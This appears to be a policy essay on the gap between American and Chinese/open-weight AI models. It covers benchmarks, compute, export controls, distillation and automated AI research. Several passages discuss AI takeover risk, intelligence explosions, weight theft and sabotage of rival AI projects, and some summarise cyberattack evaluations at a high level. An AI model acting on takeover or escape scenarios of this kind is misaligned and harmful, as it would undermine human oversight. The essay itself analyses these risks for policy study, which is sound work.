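The estimates differ even for the same model. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI and AISI each looked for the closed model it most resembled. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did the same with the Artificial Analysis index.

| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
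| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests in all fields | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher, and a model gets five attempts at each. The simulated attacks require a model to plan and carry out many steps. One involves taking over a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats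 the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there are far fewer of them.

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. But CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with the British one, and its estimate of that model's overall lag is two months shorter than its estimate for V4 Pro.

Public tests also tend to favor followers. DeepSeek claimed that V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out 11 and 7 weeks earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, though V4 Pro nearly matched the top American models at mathematics. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Applied to Epoch AI's four-month gap, that ratio would give nearly eight months.

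The private results may also understate how well Chinese models perform. People who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and the same analysis warns that a model may do worse there than on its developer's own service.

Developers can train for public tests without copying the questions. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a June 2026 review, found that GLM-5.2 was the best open model but did worse on benchmarks that were harder to train for. According to the review, GLM-5.2 was probably heavily distilled from Claude, and distilled models do best on common tasks and tests and worse on unusual ones.

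Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) tallied the results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July for its Kimi K3 model. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A reader could conclude that Kimi K3 was well ahead of a leading American model or well behind one, depending on which model they compared it with.

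Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap is hard to interpret because both scores were fairly close to the maximum of 100. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed 14% more. If faulty questions had made 12 of those points impossible to earn, DeepSeek's model would have missed 6.9 of the points it could have earned and Anthropic's 4.6, so DeepSeek's would have missed 50% more.

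On a test where scores are rising fast, a similar lag can appear as a very large gap. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, the open-weight models' seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

The measured lag also depends on which followers an analyst counts. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, more than twice the average lag of open-weight models over nearly the same period. One reason is that Meta, an American company, made many of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. Epoch's lenient test for open-weight models may explain some of the remaining difference. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the two groups largely overlapped.

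### From points to months on real scores

On April 20, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI scored at 151.6, the highest score for an open-weight model. GPT-5.4 Pro was the overall leader that day with 157.7. At the leaders' average pace of 14 points a year, the 6.1-point gap converts to 5.2 months (6.1 ÷ 14 × 12).

Comparing release dates gives almost the same lag. Google released the first model to score above 151.6, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), on November 18, 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

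Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the score gap to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at the average pace. Measured directly, the time gap was still about five months, because the leaders had passed Kimi's level in November. By May 28 it had grown to more than six months, because no open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi.

These calculations use Epoch's best estimates and ignore their margins of error. Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch's main figure of four months is lower because it allows for this uncertainty.

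Some tests measure ability by how long a task would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. The tasks leading models could handle were also doubling in length every 5.7 months, so the open models could manage tasks about half as long.

Analysts also measure the lag at different times. AISI measures it when the follower's model is released, while Epoch's May analysis measures it on every day in the period, so the measured lag grows until the follower's next good release. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 matched the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", meaning those of late March or April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by this estimate it was only about four or five months behind at release. Barry's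 figure is therefore weak evidence that the cyber gap had widened since AISI's study in July.

### Models that developers hold back

Release dates leave out the time that developers spend testing a finished model or choosing not to sell it. The correction is simple:

gap between finished models = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months after training it, and Anthropic released a better model 11½ months after GPT-4's release. If Anthropic finished its model two months before releasing it, the gap between the finished models would be 16½ months.

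Followers also delay releases. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The most important model that a leader held back in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. A comparison limited to models on public sale would omit Mythos Preview and understate the leader's capabilities.

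AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 soon matched that jump on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

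On this test, an open-weight model roughly matched a restricted one in a little over four months. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, sells closed models and so has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger of open ones. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

Epoch's index can also miss followers, because it scores only models with enough public test results. In May it had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come out a month earlier. If V4 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, the measured gap was too large.

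### From years to months, with some movement back

By Epoch AI's count, Chinese developers have been between 4 and 14 months behind American ones since 2023. American estimates from 2023 put them two or three years behind, and people who say that China closed the gap by 2025 are usually comparing that year with those estimates. Some of the apparent catch-up therefore came from early estimates that were too high. Chinese companies needed 18 months to pass GPT-4's March 2023 score, which is longer than Epoch's maximum of 14, probably because Epoch re-estimates its scores and a one-point change can decide which model counts as the first match. In Epoch's data to the end of 2025, the leading model was always American.

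DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 at mathematics in January 2025, which persuaded many people that the gap had nearly closed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. SemiAnalysis argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If so, followers were closer to the leaders in practical usefulness in 2026 than in 2025, even though the measured gap in months had hardly changed.

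Measures of the gap moved in different directions after R1. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, and the score gap rose from 7 points to 8. The plausible range for the second score gap was 7 to 11 points, so there may have been no real change. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and then 3%. CAISI concluded in the spring that the overall gap between American and Chinese models was growing, but it held fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index.

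In November, reports began to describe a gap of up to nine months. That number is the DeepSeek insiders' forecast of the gap if distillation were completely blocked. Tom's Hardware compares it with Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Nobody had measured a nine-month gap across many kinds of task.

The Artificial Analysis scores seem to support the reports. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, a gap of 9 points. By late November, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, and Chinese models did relatively badly on some of the new ones, such as a test of how often a model makes things up. The gap may well have widened, since Anthropic had just released a stronger model, but the change in points can't show by how much.

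### Access to chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed which chips are covered. After it banned the modified chips that DeepSeek used for V3, Nvidia designed another for the Chinese market, the H20. The H20 calculates at about 15% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 but has faster memory. It is therefore poor for training models but good for running them, because the chip has to read a model's weights from memory to generate each word.

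In April 2025 the US government began to require a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It agreed to allow them again that summer, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. But China's government discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips, partly to help Chinese manufacturers. Chip access has therefore depended on both governments, and no single date separates the years before the controls from the years after.

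Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, using data centers elsewhere in Asia, until the November 2026 rule against such rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that the region afterward had more computing capacity than customers wanted, which suggests that Chinese companies had been using a great deal of it.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling could therefore have been a minor source of China's advanced chips or one of the main ones.

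Chinese chips are improving but remain much slower. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed when running models (quadrillion calculations a second) | 2 | 50 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 4 | 19 to 22 |
| Speed of links to other chips (terabytes a second) | 2 | 2.6 |

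A company would need 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin in calculation speed, but only about five to match it in memory speed. The disadvantage is therefore smaller for work limited by memory speed, which includes much of the work of running a model. Companies that switch to Huawei's chips also have to rewrite software designed for Nvidia's, as DeepSeek was doing.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The model came out in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was one of the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That is good evidence that a model trained this way can be useful, though usage also depends on price.

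### Why compute limits some things more than others

Avi Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this advantage matters much more than a lead of a few months. This comes from a summary of Parrack's paper on the *Our research* page of Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle very fast AI progress.

The ratio may understate the gap between individual companies. Gul counts only three American companies at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If China has a ninth as much compute and divides it among more developers, a typical Chinese developer has less than a ninth of an American leader's compute.

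Surprisingly, Chinese models trail by only a few months. The main reason seems to be that matching an existing model takes much less compute than building it the first time. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are uncertain, but the differences are large.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

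CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5. If the compute estimates are right, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, and with less than half of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years before. Better training methods could explain this, as could distillation, which uses the leader's chips for some of the work. Neither total includes compute for the experiments a developer runs before the final training.

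Zhipu did not train a new base model for GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's announcement that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which developers teach an existing model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. The simplest explanation in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones is that Zhipu is very good at this work, having developed the GLM series since 2021.

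As with GPT-3, a follower can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. It may also be able to reach the same level with a smaller model than the leader needed to get there first. A company with too little compute to take the lead can therefore still stay fairly close behind.

Compute limits how many customers a developer can serve more directly than it limits benchmark scores. A small cluster can answer a benchmark's fixed set of questions, but each additional customer requires more chips. NDTV reports that Kimi K3 topped a programming leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026. Less than two days later, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had nearly used up its computing capacity.

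More compute also gets better work out of the same model. Lyptus Research found that when GPT-5.3 Codex could write up to two million tokens, it could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and that raising the limit to ten million extended this to 10.5 hours. A country with nine times as many chips as another could run nine times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work much longer. Parrack expects this advantage to grow as AI takes over more research, because compute will then both speed up research and provide more AI workers.

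Smaller and more efficient models offset part of the disadvantage. At list prices, one of AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But list prices may not reflect what a model costs to run. Bloomberg Intelligence describes a price war in China and thinks the country's AI industry might not become profitable until 2030.

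American companies' results show that having chips isn't enough to lead. Epoch AI estimates, very speculatively, that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher. Google also has a great many chips but did not lead in October 2026. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart.

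### Separating chips from distillation

The rental rule and the stronger defenses against distillation both arrived in the autumn of 2026, so the date of a slowdown can't show which caused it, but the kind of slowdown could. A shortage of chips should delay new base models, keep models smaller and force companies to ration their services. Moonshot's pause in July and Zhipu's delayed releases fit this pattern. Losing access to leading models' answers should mainly slow post-training, especially in programming and tool use, where worked examples help most. If Chinese companies kept releasing new base models on time but stopped making gains like those from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the defenses would be the more likely cause.

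Each measure also affects some companies more than others. A developer that owns its chips, or uses Huawei's, loses little from a ban on renting Nvidia chips abroad. If such developers fell behind as quickly as those that had rented, the ban would be a poor explanation. Defenses against distillation should likewise have little effect on a company that had rarely distilled American models. Such a company is hard to identify because US agencies and Anthropic have accused most leading Chinese developers of distillation, and few of them publish where they get their training data or computing power.

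Better evidence would come from a change in one restriction while the other stayed in place. If distillers found a new way to extract a leader's reasoning and their models improved within a few months, with no new supply of chips, the defenses had been holding them back. A lack of compute had been the constraint if the United States approved a large sale of chips and the gap shrank while the defenses held. Either comparison would take several months, because a developer needs time to train and release a model. It would also require unchanged private benchmarks, since a change in the benchmark could look like a change in the gap.

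## Whether the record tests claims about more advanced AI

Most of the evidence on catch-up since 2020 comes from companies that sold their models and, in the early years, published how they built them. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo were mainly concerned with a later stage, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The leading project might then have no products for rivals to query, and might advance so quickly that a rival a few months behind would arrive too late. Someone who expects this can accept all the measured lags and still consider them poor evidence about the lead that will matter.

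DeepSeek matched o1 when o1 was already on sale. This is good evidence about how fast a rival can match a product on the market, but weak evidence about how long a fully secret project could hide its method.

However, today's leading companies would probably enter the later stage with much the same staff, chips and security as they have now, and with whatever lead they had at the time. Bostrom compared a project's head start with the length of the takeoff. The record gives a reasonable estimate of the head start, but no one knows how long the takeoff would last. A rival seven months behind would miss a six-month takeoff but would be present for 17 months of a two-year one.

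### General claims and conditional ones

Some of the early claims should hold for any competitive technology, while others apply only under particular conditions.

| Early claim | What it depends on | Can the record test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest follower is months to a few years behind (Bostrom) | Nothing specific to advanced AI | Yes |
| Companies become less open once their results are valuable (Bostrom) | Commercial value | Yes |
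| Public methods leave compute and data as the main differences (Bostrom) | Developers publishing their methods | Yes, for the years when they did |
| Faster general progress shortens leads in months (Kokotajlo's correction) | A leader that relies mostly on public ideas | Partly |
| A close race reduces safety (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) | A race with exactly one winner | Weakly |
| A project can hoard its ideas for years (Kokotajlo, 2019) | A project that also hides its products | No |
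| A lead of months can give one project control of the world (Bostrom) | A takeoff about as short as the lead | No |
| One project runs away from all the others (Yudkowsky) | AI that improves itself faster than rivals can copy it | No |

The last three claims could be true even if every follower since 2020 had caught up within a week. The record can show whether the conditions they depend on are getting closer to being met. By late 2026, Anthropic was using unreleased models in its own research, which meets part of the condition for hoarding. But it was also selling other models to anyone who would pay, except in the countries it excludes, so it was far from a hidden project.

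Kokotajlo and Christiano, who argued about small leads in 2019, now think the later stage may be near. Thezvi reports in the newsletter *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's main scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Thezvi agrees that the risk is real but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much.

### Why the same lag can matter more

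METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. If horizons double at a steady rate, the leader's horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

METR's estimates of the doubling time include 207 days, for a slower long-run trend, and 89 days, for models released since 2024.

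| Lag | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 8 months (243 days) | 2.3 times | 6.6 times |

Suppose a follower's model can handle tasks that take a person 10 hours. With a four-month lag, the leader's model can handle 15-hour tasks on the slower trend and 26-hour tasks on the faster one. With an eight-month lag, the figures are 23 and 66 hours. The same lag in months therefore means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. The difference in hours grows even at a constant pace. With a four-month lag on the slower trend, for example, the leader's tasks stay about 1.5 times as long as the follower's while both get longer.

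These figures are only illustrations. METR's tests can measure reliably only up to about 16 hours, and the newest models exceed that, so nobody knows whether the faster trend has continued. In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how its modeling choices affect the results. Other evidence of faster progress is fairly strong, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models.

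A larger ratio doesn't always mean a larger practical advantage. If a customer only needs 10-hour tasks done, both models are adequate. The ratio matters more if an important ability, such as completing a research project unaided, requires a long horizon. Then only the leader has that ability during the lag, and the value of its lead depends on how much it can do in that time.

### What makes a lead last

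Recent writers disagree about which part of the American lead will last, and so about what the United States should protect. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the lead depends on secrets that American companies guard badly. He attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms. He expected that within a few years American algorithms would give an advantage equal to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, unless China stole them. If it did, he argues, China could make up for its weaker chips by building power stations and data centers faster.

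Aschenbrenner considered theft of the weights even more dangerous. A country that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion without training the model itself, and might overtake the original developer by being less careful. He thought that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. He wanted a longer lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to check its systems, which a two-month lead would not allow.

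Chinese developers have since stayed within several months of the leaders. There is no public evidence that they did so using stolen weights or algorithms, though some theft may have gone undetected. Published research, distillation and the developers' own work explain much of the catch-up, so guarding secrets perfectly would not have preserved the comfortable lead Aschenbrenner hoped for. His warning about an automated researcher is untested, because no one has reported the theft of such a model.

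In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would let any country use such a lead. In their example of an "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research with no human involvement, 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made the whole field only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A state that expected a rival to do this would fear either domination or a loss of control that endangered everyone.

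They therefore expect states to sabotage one another's most threatening projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would begin by spying. It might then steal weights or secretly spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks against data centers, and in an extreme case bomb them. A lead can shrink because theft helps the follower catch up or because sabotage slows the leader.

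The theory requires a rival to recognize a dangerous project in time, which would be difficult if progress is gradual. The rival would have to judge from outside whether 30% or 90% of a company's research was automated, and Anthropic's recent experience, described below, suggests that even invited experts struggle to make such judgments. Spying might provide the answer, but a wrong answer could lead to an attack on an ordinary data center. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend inspections and clear rules about which projects are acceptable.

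In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American research lead of a few months "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and algorithms. Stealing files would not give China more chips, so he puts more weight on the roughly ninefold American advantage in compute. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If both had equally capable AI, this would let the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast.

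Those two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute (√3.5 is about 1.9). The estimated speed advantage therefore depends heavily on the assumed compute ratio. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. By the same rule, American research would be about four times as fast.

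Parrack calculates that if the United States had nine times China's compute, and each country used an amount equal to half of China's total for research, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5).

Other writers think these ratios exaggerate the advantage. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones. If the next advance needs a new idea, nine times as many agents might find it only slightly earlier. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one company. When CSIS wrote, China had enough chips for training runs on the scale of xAI's cluster of about 100,000. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions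 by 2030.

CNAS (2025) expected the compute advantage to reinforce itself and the gap in capability to widen. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag of open-weight models rose only from three months to four. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers one explanation, arguing that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A comparison of the best models could therefore miss much of the American advantage.

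The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* takes the opposite view, that capabilities will spread whatever the leaders do. It describes AI as a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". Competitors keep replicating one another's advances, so on this view the countries that use AI widely benefit most economically. China looks strong by that standard, with more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models built on them.

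The commercial record supports this view more than it supports the others, since no developer has kept an advance to itself for long. The article understates the Chinese lag at two or three months, which is shorter than most measurements. More importantly, its claim that no threshold exists is a prediction about AI that nobody has built. If automated research speeds up the leader more than its followers, the history of quick copying could be misleading.

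### Anthropic's faster research

The best evidence on automated research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main conclusion, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

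Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

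The index may overstate improvement in other work because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, employees said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

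Outsiders also can't check METR's judgment about what caused the speedup, which is the most important step, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

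That explanation is evidence that Anthropic believes rivals could speed up their research by reading about its methods, without access to its weights or staff. But the company would have a commercial reason to keep those methods secret even if it didn't believe this.

The speedup is hard to see from outside the companies. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Comparisons of released models could therefore show a stable gap while the gap between the companies' best internal models widened.

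OpenAI is also trying to automate research and says it is making strong progress toward building an AI researcher by March 2028. But only METR's study of Anthropic involved this much outside access, and a speedup at one company doesn't show whether its followers are speeding up too.

### Whether copying gets easier or harder

A calculation shows why the followers' speed matters so much. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace. The table shows where they stand a year later and measures the difference in ability in months of progress at the old pace.

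| What the follower does | Time gap | Difference in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 9 months | 18 months of progress |
| Copies new advances with the same six-month delay | 6 months | 12 months of progress |
| Doubles its own pace as well | 3 months | 6 months of progress |

In the first case, the leader makes 24 months of progress in a year and the follower makes 12, so the gap between them grows from six months of progress to 18. The leader reached the follower's new level three months into the year, so its lead in calendar time is nine months. The last case repeats Kokotajlo's correction that when everyone speeds up equally, a lead shrinks in calendar time. Automated research can therefore lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on how much of it followers can use.

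Copying a product gets harder if the leader keeps its best models for its own research. Followers can't query those models to distill them, and they may not know which new method is worth trying. METR's missing evidence is an early example. The leader also has more compute than followers and can turn it directly into research by running more copies of a model. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that small initial advantages in the capacity to run models can then compound into a large lead.

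The leader will struggle to keep all of this private, because programming is a large part of AI research and also one of the main things AI companies sell. ChinaTalk points out that when a customer uses Claude to write software, the edits and tests usually run on the customer's own computer. Anthropic can hide the model's reasoning, but the customer still sees what the model did. A rival can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically, and so gain some of the skills of an automated researcher from a product meant for ordinary programmers.

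Theft becomes much more valuable if an AI system makes the judgments that experienced researchers now make about which experiments to try, because that ability is stored in the weights, which a thief can copy. A thief could also copy the system's notes on its failed experiments. A follower that stole both would have something close to the leader's research department, although it would need its own chips to run many copies of the system.

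Automated research therefore seems likely to help a leader against followers that depend on its products and published work, but also to make the leader more vulnerable to a competent thief. This favors Parrack's view as long as the leader's model weights are secure, and Aschenbrenner's if they are not. The view that everything spreads quickly would be strongest if followers could build good automated researchers from public models a few months old, but no one has yet tested this publicly.

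Even a determined leader might not get far ahead quickly, for reasons described in abstracts published by Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think that AI improving AI software could produce runaway progress, but they consider two obstacles. Training a new system takes months, and finding better algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They see possible ways around both. Toby Ord stresses the time needed to get from one generation of AI to the next. If that remains several months, a follower that trails by a similar time is only about one generation behind.

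### What this means for pausing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would continue and take the lead.

That depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. The second figure starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should be worth about 13 months, of which distillation recovers about half. This model is rough, but DeepSeek insiders reportedly estimate that distillation saves the company three to six months,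 which is only slightly lower.

If the United States limited the compute its companies could use for research, it would lose part of its lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally, each accounts for about three of the 13 months. Halving American research compute would then shorten the lead by roughly three months. ChinaTalk considers it unlikely that such limits would eliminate the lead.

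Delaying releases might not shrink the true gap. If American companies held each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. But the companies could continue automated research during the delay, and many supporters of a pause want to slow that research.

A single American company could pause for much less time than the United States as a whole without losing its lead. Chinese developers are months behind, but since early 2024 leading models have held first place for a median of only about seven weeks, and the model that took over was usually also American. A company that stopped for six months on its own would probably fall behind its American competitors. Common rules therefore matter more than any one company's promise to pause.

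Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect rival powers to respect a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Parrack proposes that American companies do research more slowly than they could but keep selling their products, whether or not China stops. He thinks this might delay them little, since accidents and forced pauses had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026. Forethought, summarizing his paper, warns that the plan becomes much riskier if export controls fail at the same time.

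In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that slowing down would be worth it. They find good evidence that AI research is becoming more automated, but less evidence that this will greatly speed up progress or cause severe harm. They would first set thresholds for dangerous automation, and move resources to safer work if a company crossed one. They would also try to extend the American lead to gain time to manage the risks.

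Secure model weights matter for all these plans. If China stole the leader's best model at the start of a six-month pause, it could spend all six months building on it. Parrack estimates that a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast as China. At that rate, China would make about as much progress during the pause as the American company normally makes in three months.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI doubles the speed of the company's research. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was close to a doubling, and the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have passed that point already.
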